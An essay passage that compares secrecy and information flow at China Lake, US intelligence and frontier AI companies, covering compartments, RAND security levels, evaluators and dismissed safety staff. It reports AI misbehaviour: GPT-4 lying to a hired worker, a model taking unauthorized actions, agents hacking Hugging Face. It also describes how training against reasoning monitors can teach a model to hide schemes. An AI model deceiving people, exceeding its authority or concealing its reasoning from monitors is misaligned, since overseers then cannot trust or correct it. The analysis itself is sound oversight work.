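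The Navy wanted radar-guided missiles because radar works through clouds. William McLean, a physicist at China Lake, thought such missiles would be too complicated to work reliably. He proposed a simple one that would steer toward the heat of an enemy aircraft, and he reasoned that pilots hardly ever attacked through clouds. *Sidewinder* (1989), an article in Invention & Technology co-written by Howard Wilcox, who later ran the project, describes how the team worked.

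McLean had people develop five designs for the missile's heat-seeking head at the same time, then kept the best. A technician, Sidney Crockett, worked out how to stop the missile from rolling: small wheels mounted on the rear wings, which the passing air would spin. (At Los Alamos, a technician could not have attended the colloquium.) McLean thought plain rectangular wings and fins would be good enough. Lee Jagiello, the only aerodynamicist, disagreed and eventually got swept-back ones.

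The team also got bad news quickly, because an engineer had built a device that turned the radio signals from a test flight into a readable photograph in less than an hour. By September 1953 the team had fired more than a dozen missiles without success. After another failure, the record showed that the missile had lost its target just as the motor burned out, which suggested that some retaining pins had snapped. The team fitted stronger pins to an identical missile, and on September 11 it passed within six inches of a target drone.

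In his 2004 paper, Westrum adds that managers across the laboratory gave individuals unusual latitude to develop their own ideas and let them bootleg money from routine projects to pay for more creative ones. A "community of good judgment" kept track of people's credentials and whom they had trained under, and tried to match people with jobs. Westrum doesn't explain in detail how this worked, but it would help information flow, since someone with a puzzling result would know whose opinion was worth having.

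### Who was kept in the dark

Distance, secrecy and a senior ally protected these habits from the rest of the Navy. Kistler and Glen (1990) write in *Notable Achievements of the Naval Weapons Center*, the laboratory's own report, that there was no large city within 80 miles and that the laboratory kept a low profile because so much of its work was classified. In 1951 Admiral William Parsons, deputy chief of the Navy's ordnance bureau, saw the missile and ordered that China Lake, not Washington, would direct most of the work.

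Before that, disguise was the main protection for McLean's project. According to Westrum, China Lake had orders to test guided missiles but not to develop them, so the project was called "Local Fuze Project 602" and later "Feasibility Study 567". Its early money came from discretionary funds and a budget for fuzes.

This is hard to fit into Westrum's scheme. Inside the laboratory, information went to whoever needed it. But the Navy officials paying for the work presumably needed to know what it was, and their subordinates misled them. The people at China Lake could answer that they were serving the Navy's real mission, which officials in Washington had misunderstood. They turned out to be right, and the Sidewinder became one of the most successful missiles ever made. If the missile had failed, we might remember China Lake as a laboratory that hid its spending from its superiors.

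The team's dealings with the Air Force were no more candid. In 1955 Trevor Gardner, an assistant secretary of the Air Force, was persuaded over breakfast that the Air Force needed the missile. He promised to commission a study and tell the analysts what to conclude, and they reached that conclusion. Air Force officials then asked for a test above 50,000 feet. The pilots reported that all six missiles had homed on their targets, and the Air Force accepted the weapon. Photographs available several months later showed that all six had missed.

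Kistler and Glen describe a happier relationship, in which the Navy's commands "allowed—in fact, directed" the laboratory's achievements. They were writing partly for readers at headquarters, which probably made them more polite. Westrum says the rest of the system hated China Lake. Parsons's decision suggests that both accounts are partly true.

Even admirers of the arrangement doubt that anyone could repeat it. According to the Air University Press review of his book *Sidewinder*, Westrum thinks no government laboratory could work this way now. Wilcox writes that the budgeting behind the missile might put people in jail today.

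### From "need to know" to "need to share"

American intelligence agencies compartmentalize information by default, which can keep it from people who need it. In January 2000 the CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar, later one of the September 11 hijackers, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had an American visa. Nobody put him on a watchlist until August 2001, and by then he was in the United States.

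*How to Do It?*, the 9/11 Commission report's chapter on reorganizing the government, blames security practices left over from the Cold War for discouraging officials from sharing information. They risked criminal, civil or internal penalties for sharing it with another agency and could expect few rewards, but there was no punishment for failing to share. The commission called this a "need-to-know" culture and wanted to replace it with a "need-to-share" culture.

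The commission proposed that an agency separate what it had learned from how it had learned it, so that a report would begin in a form that many people could read. Anyone who needed more detail would ask for it, requests would be granted or refused according to rules, and the network would record who had looked at what. The commission reasoned that an expert may never ask a question unless he can first see the clue that prompts it, which is close to the lesson of Oak Ridge. The underlying design came from a task force assembled by the Markle Foundation, which argued for it, along with rules on privacy and oversight, in *Moving from ‘Need to Know’ to ‘Need to Share’* (2004).

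But the commission did not think sharing was enough. It wrote that failures in "information sharing" were a symptom of having nobody in charge of a case who could assign work across agencies. It also noticed that officials had begun to circulate practically every reported threat, "however dubious". Someone who receives every report may still miss the important warning because it doesn't stand out.

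Wider sharing also made larger leaks possible. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents, including about 250,000 State Department cables from a shared military network. The State Department cut that network's access to its cables, and in 2011 President Obama ordered new safeguards and a task force on insider threats. After Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a vast number of files from the National Security Agency in 2013, the agency began requiring two people to be present for some system administration work. An audit trail can show who took files, but only afterward unless somebody is monitoring it at the time.

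### What the open institutions had in common

Size probably explains much of the difference. Suppose one vetted person in 10,000 would leak secrets in a given year. A colloquium of 400 people would then have about one chance in 25 of containing a leaker that year, while a network open to 500,000 people would contain 50 on average. The assumed rate is low, since Los Alamos had at least four spies in under three years, but the contrast holds at any plausible rate. China Lake's missile team was small too, with just over 200 people at the laboratory by 1953, and by then its flexibility was already disappearing.

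Los Alamos and China Lake also chose their people carefully, and those people mostly agreed on the purpose of their work. Feynman at first refused to join the bomb project, but he changed his mind within minutes because he feared Germany would build a bomb first. Most of his colleagues felt the same, though the physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb program. At China Lake people worked late for little or no extra pay and talked about rocket motors at parties.

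Finally, both laboratories put the security boundary around the whole institution, so a scientist with a doubt could take it to another group without permission. This freedom did not extend to people outside the boundary, such as those at Oak Ridge in the case of Los Alamos, or the Navy's budget officials in the case of China Lake. The CIA's outer boundary likewise separated it from the rest of the American government.

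### Where AI companies differ

A frontier AI developer can copy some of this. It can vet its staff, and its research teams may be no larger than the colloquium. But AI researchers can quit and soon be working for a competitor, which nobody at Los Alamos could do. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Researchers who leave take what they know with them, legally or not, and California, where many of these companies are based, largely refuses to enforce noncompete agreements. Westrum notes that Boeing's engineers also carried expertise and ideas from one project to the next, but they stayed within one company. AI companies therefore have a reason to compartmentalize information that Oppenheimer didn't have, and several have restricted what their own staff can see.

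The shared mission is also less secure at an AI company, where a tester's finding can delay a product that the company needs to sell. Everyone at China Lake wanted to know why the missile kept missing, because a missile that misses is useless, but a model that can help someone break into computer systems may still be a very good product. Commercial companies can still have a generative culture. Westrum recounts that in 1956 Boeing's chief executive, William Allen, told Congress that the company put 75 percent of its profits back into research and development, and Westrum admires the Boeing of that period.

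The commission's idea of separating a finding from the methods behind it may suit AI companies better than copying the colloquium. A rival would pay a great deal for a training method but much less to learn that a safeguard doesn't work, so a company could restrict access to the method and still share the warning widely among its staff. This would not work for every fault, because people sometimes need the method to understand the danger, as the workers at Oak Ridge needed some physics. Competitors would still not get the warning, even if they relied on the same kind of safeguard.

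## How AI companies restricted information, 2019 to 2026

For most of the 2010s, the leading AI laboratories published their methods and often their models. OpenAI broke with this practice in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could fluently continue almost any text. It held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

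Critics suspected the announcement was a publicity stunt. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it and later co-founded Anthropic, defended it in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He remembered it as an experiment by people who didn't know what was dangerous and wanted to establish a norm of being careful. He conceded that readers' opinions of the organization had affected how they took the announcement. Even earlier, Amodei had written a document on what makes AI models improve and shown it to only a few people, partly inspired by the physicist Leo Szilard, who had kept his early nuclear work secret.

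In March 2023 OpenAI published a long technical report on GPT-4 but left out the model's size and design, the data, the hardware and the training method. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point, and that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in earlier years. The report did have many pages on the problems testers had found, including an episode in which the model lied to a hired worker to get him to solve a CAPTCHA.

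### Compartments and locked weights

By 2023 Anthropic was also restricting information among its own staff. In the same interview, Amodei described "compute multipliers", design changes that make training more efficient and so have the same effect as adding computers. Anthropic told employees about a multiplier only if they needed to know. A very small number of people could leak all the secrets, and a larger number could leak one. He called this the standard strategy of intelligence agencies and resistance cells, and he encouraged other companies to adopt it. If everyone at a company of 1,000 people knows every secret, he said, "I guarantee you have a leaker", and also a spy.

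In 2024, the American policy research organization RAND proposed five security levels for protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. Each level adds to the one before and aims to stop a stronger kind of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the rules on access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Staff get only the access their work requires, and the company logs it |
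| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers and never on laptops |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Fewer people have access, and they work through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Access goes through special hardware, and the company sometimes tests employees' integrity |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The company isolates the weights to an extreme degree |

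Cutting access to weights at RAND's third level restricts information less than you might expect, because most people who use a model don't need to read its weights. A tester can question the model through software that doesn't let them copy it. A company could follow RAND's advice and still have hundreds of employees looking for faults.

The fourth level is harder to reconcile with Westrum's generative type, because RAND's policies for it include "prioritizing leak prevention over other organizational goals". RAND means leaks of the weights, but employees who learn that their company ranks its goals this way may hesitate to pass on a warning that contains sensitive details.

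RAND deliberately left a model's design out of these levels. The design contains much less information than the weights, so an engineer can remember it and take it elsewhere, and many more people need to know it than need access to the weights.

### Embargoes and tents

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Current and former employees also said the company was reluctant to publish papers that made its Gemini models look worse than competing models. Delaying a paper can keep useful methods from rivals, but withholding unfavorable comparisons mainly protects Google's reputation, so it is closer to the response to trouble that Westrum calls public relations.

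Three months later, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relayed another Financial Times report, about "tenting" at OpenAI. Only people "read in" to a project could see its code and data or take part in conversations about it. OpenAI had used tenting for o1, a model code-named Strawberry that reasons at length before answering. According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only employees with clearance could discuss Strawberry in shared office space.

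The tents slowed work and made it harder for teams to collaborate. "You either had everything or nothing," one insider said, but added that OpenAI was gradually giving more people access to just the things they needed. OpenAI reportedly tightened security faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's answers. Tents could not have prevented that training, since anyone can collect answers from a public product.

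In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extended RAND's levels to methods and know-how, which RAND had earlier set aside. Their second level is an informal rule that teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. At the third, each compartment has a code word and its own nondisclosure agreement. At the fifth, researchers work in separate shielded buildings and may have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't recommend a particular level, and they note that even the second departs from the open sharing common at many organizations. Their experts disagreed sharply about whether the stricter measures were worth the harm to collaboration. Of the 20 people in their workshop, one listed AI research as an area of expertise and one listed AI safety. The other specialties were almost all in security, so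 the participants probably knew more about leaks than about how warnings fail to get through.

OpenAI has also restricted its own employees' access to a model because of how the model behaved. IT Brief UK reported that during a limited internal rollout, a model that could work for long periods took actions its users had not authorized. OpenAI halted access, added tests based on the incidents, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then restored limited access. Its earlier tests had missed the behavior, and it found the problem only because staff were using the model under supervision. If a company lets only the people who built a new model use it, the company will get fewer warnings of this kind.

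### The case for keeping secrets

The potential gain from theft helps justify these measures. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, and puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Somebody who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and can use the model without safeguards or monitoring. Nobody can take the copies back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

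States pose the greatest threat of theft. Amodei admitted in 2023 that if a state made stealing Anthropic's weights its top priority, it would succeed. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Sella Nevo, who worked on both sets of security levels, said he worried less about current models than about future ones, which could plausibly matter to national security within two years.

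Rivals might gain an advantage just by learning a company's training methods, without stealing any files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months because methods improved. At that rate, two years of improvements would let a company train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing. Some of these methods are simple enough to explain in a short conversation. The experts the group consulted therefore worried most about people, including well-meaning employees who say too much at a conference.

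Secrecy can also give a company time to act on bad news. A company that is a year ahead can delay a release for three months while it fixes what a tester found. If its methods leak and its rivals catch up, it could lose the lead by delaying, and its managers will be less willing to hear the tester out. The last reason for secrecy is to prevent misuse, since a published method might make a dangerous capability easier to build and the company can't choose who reads the paper.

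Most of these are reasons to keep information from outsiders. The reason to keep it from employees is that some may be spies or talk carelessly. That risk justifies limiting knowledge of a training method to 50 people, but it is a much weaker reason to hide a faulty safeguard from employees.

### Four flows of information

Information can flow from an AI company to the public, to other companies, across its own teams, and upward to its safety staff and board. Restrictions since 2019 have affected all four flows, but Westrum's generative type requires only those across teams and upward.

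Westrum defined his types by what happens inside an organization, so he could call a secret laboratory like China Lake generative. Withholding information from the public still has an indirect drawback, because outside researchers can't tell a company about a mistake in a method they have never seen. OpenAI's readers, for example, could not check how it had trained GPT-4.

Westrum's definition doesn't cover the flow of information between companies, though the Roselawn crash showed the danger when a manufacturer knows of a fault and airlines don't. Amodei said that leaks of competitors' designs help Anthropic in a narrow sense but are bad for everyone in the long run. His argument supports each company guarding its own methods, but it doesn't rule out companies warning one another about faults.

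The flow of information across teams corresponds to bridging, which generative organizations encourage and a tent is designed to restrict. People inside the tent may still talk very freely, as they did at Los Alamos, so a tented company could get an excellent score on DORA's team-based survey.

Information also has to reach somebody who can stop a release. In 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board the power to delay a release over safety concerns, but directors can use that power only if somebody tells them in time. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release in 2022 from Twitter.

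A dispute in August 2026 concerned OpenAI's safety organization below board level. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams now handle areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

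Under this arrangement, a specialist who sits with a research team is more likely to hear what it is building, but she may find it harder to oppose colleagues she works with every day. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave its Technical Authorities a separate route for taking objections to its leadership, partly for this reason. OpenAI has a similar route if Jain can take an objection to the board without going through the research managers.

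### An evaluator outside the tent

In Westrum's generative organizations, people ask "who needs the information now?" One objection is that people can't answer this if they don't know what others are working on.

Suppose 60 people are training a new model inside a tent, a project whose details are kept from everyone else. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and during training a second model penalizes any reasoning that looks dishonest. An evaluator outside the tent must then find out whether the finished model schemes against its users. Her best test is to read its reasoning, so she reads 1,000 examples, finds nothing suspicious and reports that the model looks safe.

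Her result is worth very little, because the training may have taught the model to keep its schemes out of its written reasoning. Amodei likewise says developers should never train a model against checks based on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because the checks would lose their value.

The evaluator in this story doesn't know there is anything to ask about the training method, although nobody is hiding anything from her. When the project's leader considers who needs to know about the method, he thinks of the people who run the training, because he doesn't know how her test works.

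Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow a request through their levels in a much easier case. In their example, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data, wants to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the data.

| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | Who decides what she needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe | Dr. Chen |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | The team leader |
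| 3 | A cleared researcher writes a summary without the secret details, and the transfer sets off an alert because it is the first between the two teams | The compartment's owner |
| 4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark identifying her as the recipient | Two people with authority over the compartment |
| 5 | Administrators pass on her request, two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it and staff deliver it by hand | People whose names she isn't allowed to know |

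She gets an answer at every level, but only because she already knows that the recipe exists and matters to her work. The evaluator knows neither, so she would get nothing at the second level or above, though at the first she could have come across the training method by browsing.

The third level could also make a good evaluator look like a spy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want software to watch for employees who request material from many compartments, as a spy would, but an evaluator who asks every project awkward questions would make the same kind of requests.

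The fourth level includes "canary traps", slightly altered versions of a training recipe or internal document that let the company trace a leak to whoever received that version. An evaluator who receives one may plan her tests around a training setting that nobody used. Westrum wanted information to arrive with its details intact, but a canary trap deliberately changes some of them.

### Warnings without recipes

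A defender of compartments can reply that only information about the design has to stay inside the compartment, while information about hazards can leave it. In the example, the warning "Don't rely on this model's written reasoning, because we trained against it" would have been enough. The project could have sent it to every evaluator in the company without describing the training method any further.

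That works only if somebody inside the project recognizes the sentence as a warning. Suppose the project has 40 secrets and the evaluator has 12 tests. Finding out which secrets invalidate which tests would mean checking 480 pairs, but the project's staff can see only the secrets and the evaluator can see only the tests. The easiest solution is for her to publish what each test assumes, since her assumptions aren't secret. One of them would be "nobody has trained the model to make its reasoning look honest." The staff then check the 12 assumptions against what they know and tell her which ones are false.

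Her list can't include an assumption she has never noticed she is making. A "false" also reveals a little about the method, so the separation between hazards and design isn't complete.

The split has worked to some extent between companies, which have even stronger reasons to guard their designs. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Airlines have also pooled safety data for years while competing for passengers. The agreement shows that the Forum's members have a way to share this information, but outsiders can't see how much they share.

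In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic went further. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's models cooperated too readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI didn't have to explain how it had trained them. However, the companies tested models that were already on sale, so the results came too late to affect the decision to release them. This kind of test also can't find problems that can be found only by knowing the training method, such as the one in the tent.

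Embarrassment can also stop hazard information. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to the company denied that it blocks such papers and said that it gives other companies time to fix a flaw first. If the denial is right, giving them that time is a good model for sharing hazards, because some are dangerous to publish immediately. For example, reporting that a safeguard on biology questions fails is a useful warning, but publishing the exact wording that gets past the safeguard would also help people misuse the model.

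When a hazard can't be separated from the design, someone from the safety staff needs access to the restricted project. The companies' published policies are more specific about reports than about access. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the leadership. Under Anthropic's policy, as it stood in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were sufficient and shared the decision with the board. Neither policy appears to explicitly give evaluators the right to enter a restricted project, and report writers can include only what they know.

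Giving evaluators that right would increase the risk of leaks. If five people at a company know every secret, clearing one evaluator for everything raises the number who could leak it all to six. Clearing a safety team of 20 raises it to 25, which gives a foreign intelligence service five times as many people to approach as before. A sensible compromise would be to clear one or two evaluators per project and let them tell the others which tests to distrust.

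Those evaluators would also need a way to report what they find. The nondisclosure agreements that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe at their third level each cover a single compartment, so an evaluator who finds a serious fault may not be free to describe it to a director who hasn't signed one. Their second level includes protection for whistleblowers, but an employee shouldn't have to become a whistleblower to tell the board about a fault. The agreement could name the directors as people she may tell.

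## What happened to people who raised concerns at AI companies

When someone at an AI company brings unwelcome news, managers have to decide how to treat that person and whether to act on the news. One decision doesn't determine the other, since a company can listen politely and change nothing, or fire someone and later do what they recommended.

Most of the public cases end with the employee leaving in disputed circumstances. The former employee usually gives a detailed account, while the company, which may have legal reasons to say little, gives a sentence or two. Outsiders can often find out what the employee said and whether the company changed course, but seldom why the employee left.

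### Google, 2020 to 2022

Timnit Gebru co-led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, which Google was building. These models use a lot of energy, pick up prejudices from their training text and write so fluently that readers assume the models understand. Her managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if they wouldn't tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. She also e-mailed colleagues to complain about how Google treated women and minorities. In December Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, and cited her e-mail to colleagues. Gebru says she never resigned. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and had reached reviewers too late.

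More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologized to staff for the doubts the episode had raised, and Google revised its procedures for reviewing research. But in February 2021 it fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, who had searched her e-mail for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google said she had moved confidential files out of the company. Gebru's account is that Google punished her, though by Google's account it hurried along a departure she had only threatened. Google didn't change its mind about the paper, which appeared in March without its approval.

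In 2022 Google fired an engineer, Blake Lemoine, who believed that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google's staff had examined his claim and rejected it, and he had then published his conversations with the chatbot. Most outside researchers also rejected the claim. A company can therefore investigate a concern, reasonably reject it and still fire the person who raised it.

### OpenAI's board and the departures of 2024

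In the fall of 2023, senior executives took bad news to OpenAI's board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman, the chief executive, of a pattern of lying. He later testified that he had sent it as a disappearing e-mail because he feared a leak. On November 17 the board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it, and gave the staff almost no details. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. A law firm later cleared him, according to The Decoder.

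OpenAI's board listened to the messengers and acted on what they said, which is uncommon. Its decision failed because the directors had told the staff too little to win their support, and three directors focused on AI safety then lost their seats. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI afterward, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks of very advanced AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

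Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He says he later sent it to some directors after a serious security incident, and that human resources formally warned him for it. In April 2024 OpenAI fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

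If he is right about the formal warning, OpenAI punished him for taking a security problem to the people who oversee the company. OpenAI did tighten its security a great deal over the next year, as he had wanted, but probably more because it feared DeepSeek than because of his memo.

Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Altman publicly replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. OpenAI then dissolved the team. By August, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months (Fortune, 2024). Leike's case fits Westrum's bureaucratic type best, because his superiors let him argue for a long time but put the resources elsewhere.

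### The price of speaking after leaving

OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. Its documents allowed it to cancel the shares of anyone who refused, including vested shares, which employees had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an article arguing for a new law.

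OpenAI withdrew these terms in May 2024, after the news site Vox reported them. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, according to VCPost's *Former OpenAI Workers Issue Stark Warning* (2024). That may well be true, but a threat of this kind works even if no one carries it out. It also limits what outsiders can learn, since they can't tell whether a former employee is silent because of a contract or because they left content. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar promises, though not tied to vested shares, and released the people who had signed them.

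In June 2024, 13 current and former employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat counted 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and about half signed anonymously. They asked companies to do four things:

- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts
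- support "a culture of open criticism"
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

*What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, an article in Platformer, criticized the signatories for calling OpenAI reckless but giving few details. The criticism is fair, since nobody can check a warning without details, but most of the details were confidential, which was the signatories' point. Their fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee alone would judge when the other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline.

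Former staff have sometimes helped to change a company's decision from outside. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them argue against the company's plan to restructure itself, and Fortune reported that several then signed an open letter opposing it. In May, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. The former employees were only partly responsible, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had the power to block the plan, were also pressing OpenAI.

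### Microsoft and xAI

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found in December 2023 that the company's image generator produced violent and sexual pictures from innocent requests. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, which had made the underlying model. When he published an open letter, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, and within days of the press coverage Microsoft blocked some of the requests he had complained about. Microsoft neglected him until he went outside the company, and then made what Westrum would call a local fix.

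The case at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rests on one side's allegations. Devin Kim, an early engineer there, sued in June 2026, claiming that the company had fired him for trying to put safeguards on its chatbot, Grok. According to Kim, Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected it and fired Kim in September 2025, just before Kim was to give company leaders a presentation on safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that xAI had not immediately responded. If Kim's account is right, one manager stopped news that Musk wanted, which would not fit well with Westrum's view that staff take their cues from the leader.

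### Policies and laws

OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published such a policy in full. The same month a group led by Karl Koch, who co-wrote the article on whistleblower law, began campaigning for the others to publish theirs. Publication matters because an employee deciding whether to report something may not want to risk attracting attention by asking for the rules. But a published policy doesn't show how managers treat the people who use it.

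Legislators have gone further. The table compares two laws with a bill that, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), was still pending in Congress in early November.

| | Whom it protects | What the report must concern | Whom they may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents | A specific danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
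| The EU's whistleblower directive, which covers the AI Act from August 2026 | Current and former workers, and contractors | A breach of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in limited circumstances, the public |
| The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, and contractors | A security weakness, a breach of federal law on AI, or a failure to respond to a specific public danger | Federal officials, Congress or a supervisor |

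SB 53 covers companies that ignore reports as well as those that punish the people who make them. Large developers must give staff an anonymous reporting channel, send each person who uses it monthly updates on what the company is doing about the report, and pass reports to their directors every quarter. The law also makes a retaliatory motive easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway.

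In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that she had raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her objections played no part in the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. People outside the company can't tell which account is right.

The laws fit many of the earlier cases poorly. Leike complained that his team was short of resources, which broke no law. The Right to Warn signatories objected to agreements that kept them from discussing risks that no law yet covered. None of the three measures clearly protects someone who talks to an outside safety researcher, which became the central issue at OpenAI in the fall of 2026.

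### Pacing, and a resignation

In July 2026 employees of several AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. More than 1,100 people had signed it at launch, and the signatories eventually included 394 OpenAI employees, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). Signing with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than objecting alone, because a company can't easily fire them all. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, but it asked for coordinated action, so each company could endorse it without slowing down by itself.

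Jacob Coxon, who worked on the main stage of training models, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". He told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months and had left before any of his shares vested. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to three years at the lab, but he had spent most of that time at OpenAI. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He feared what competitive pressure would lead it to do later.

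Coxon was challenging his employer's mission rather than reporting a fault that his managers had ignored, and Westrum's scheme barely covers that kind of dissent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was correct and that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A company where a senior researcher can write this under his own name tolerates at least some bad news about itself. The reply is only moderate evidence of that tolerance, though, because Anthropic's leaders have warned about such risks for years. The company's response to a specific finding that would delay a particular model would be a harder test.

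Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Altman both endorsed pacing soon afterward, but neither company left the race. The day before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, critics led by the Center for AI Safety accused it of racing toward superintelligence.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, 2026. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The three had been worried about new model designs that reason for longer without writing down their steps, which would make it harder to check what a model is doing.

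In August Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal that companies should agree not to build such models. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had written a similar proposal. Balesni says that OpenAI authorized him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing his own proposal. Meanwhile Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR was investigating how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face that July. Korbak argued internally that METR should have more access. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, and METR was allowed a limited inquiry.

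On September 1 The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. OpenAI started a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

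OpenAI and the researchers disagree about nearly everything that followed.

| | What the researcher says | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job | It has not linked the firings to METR |
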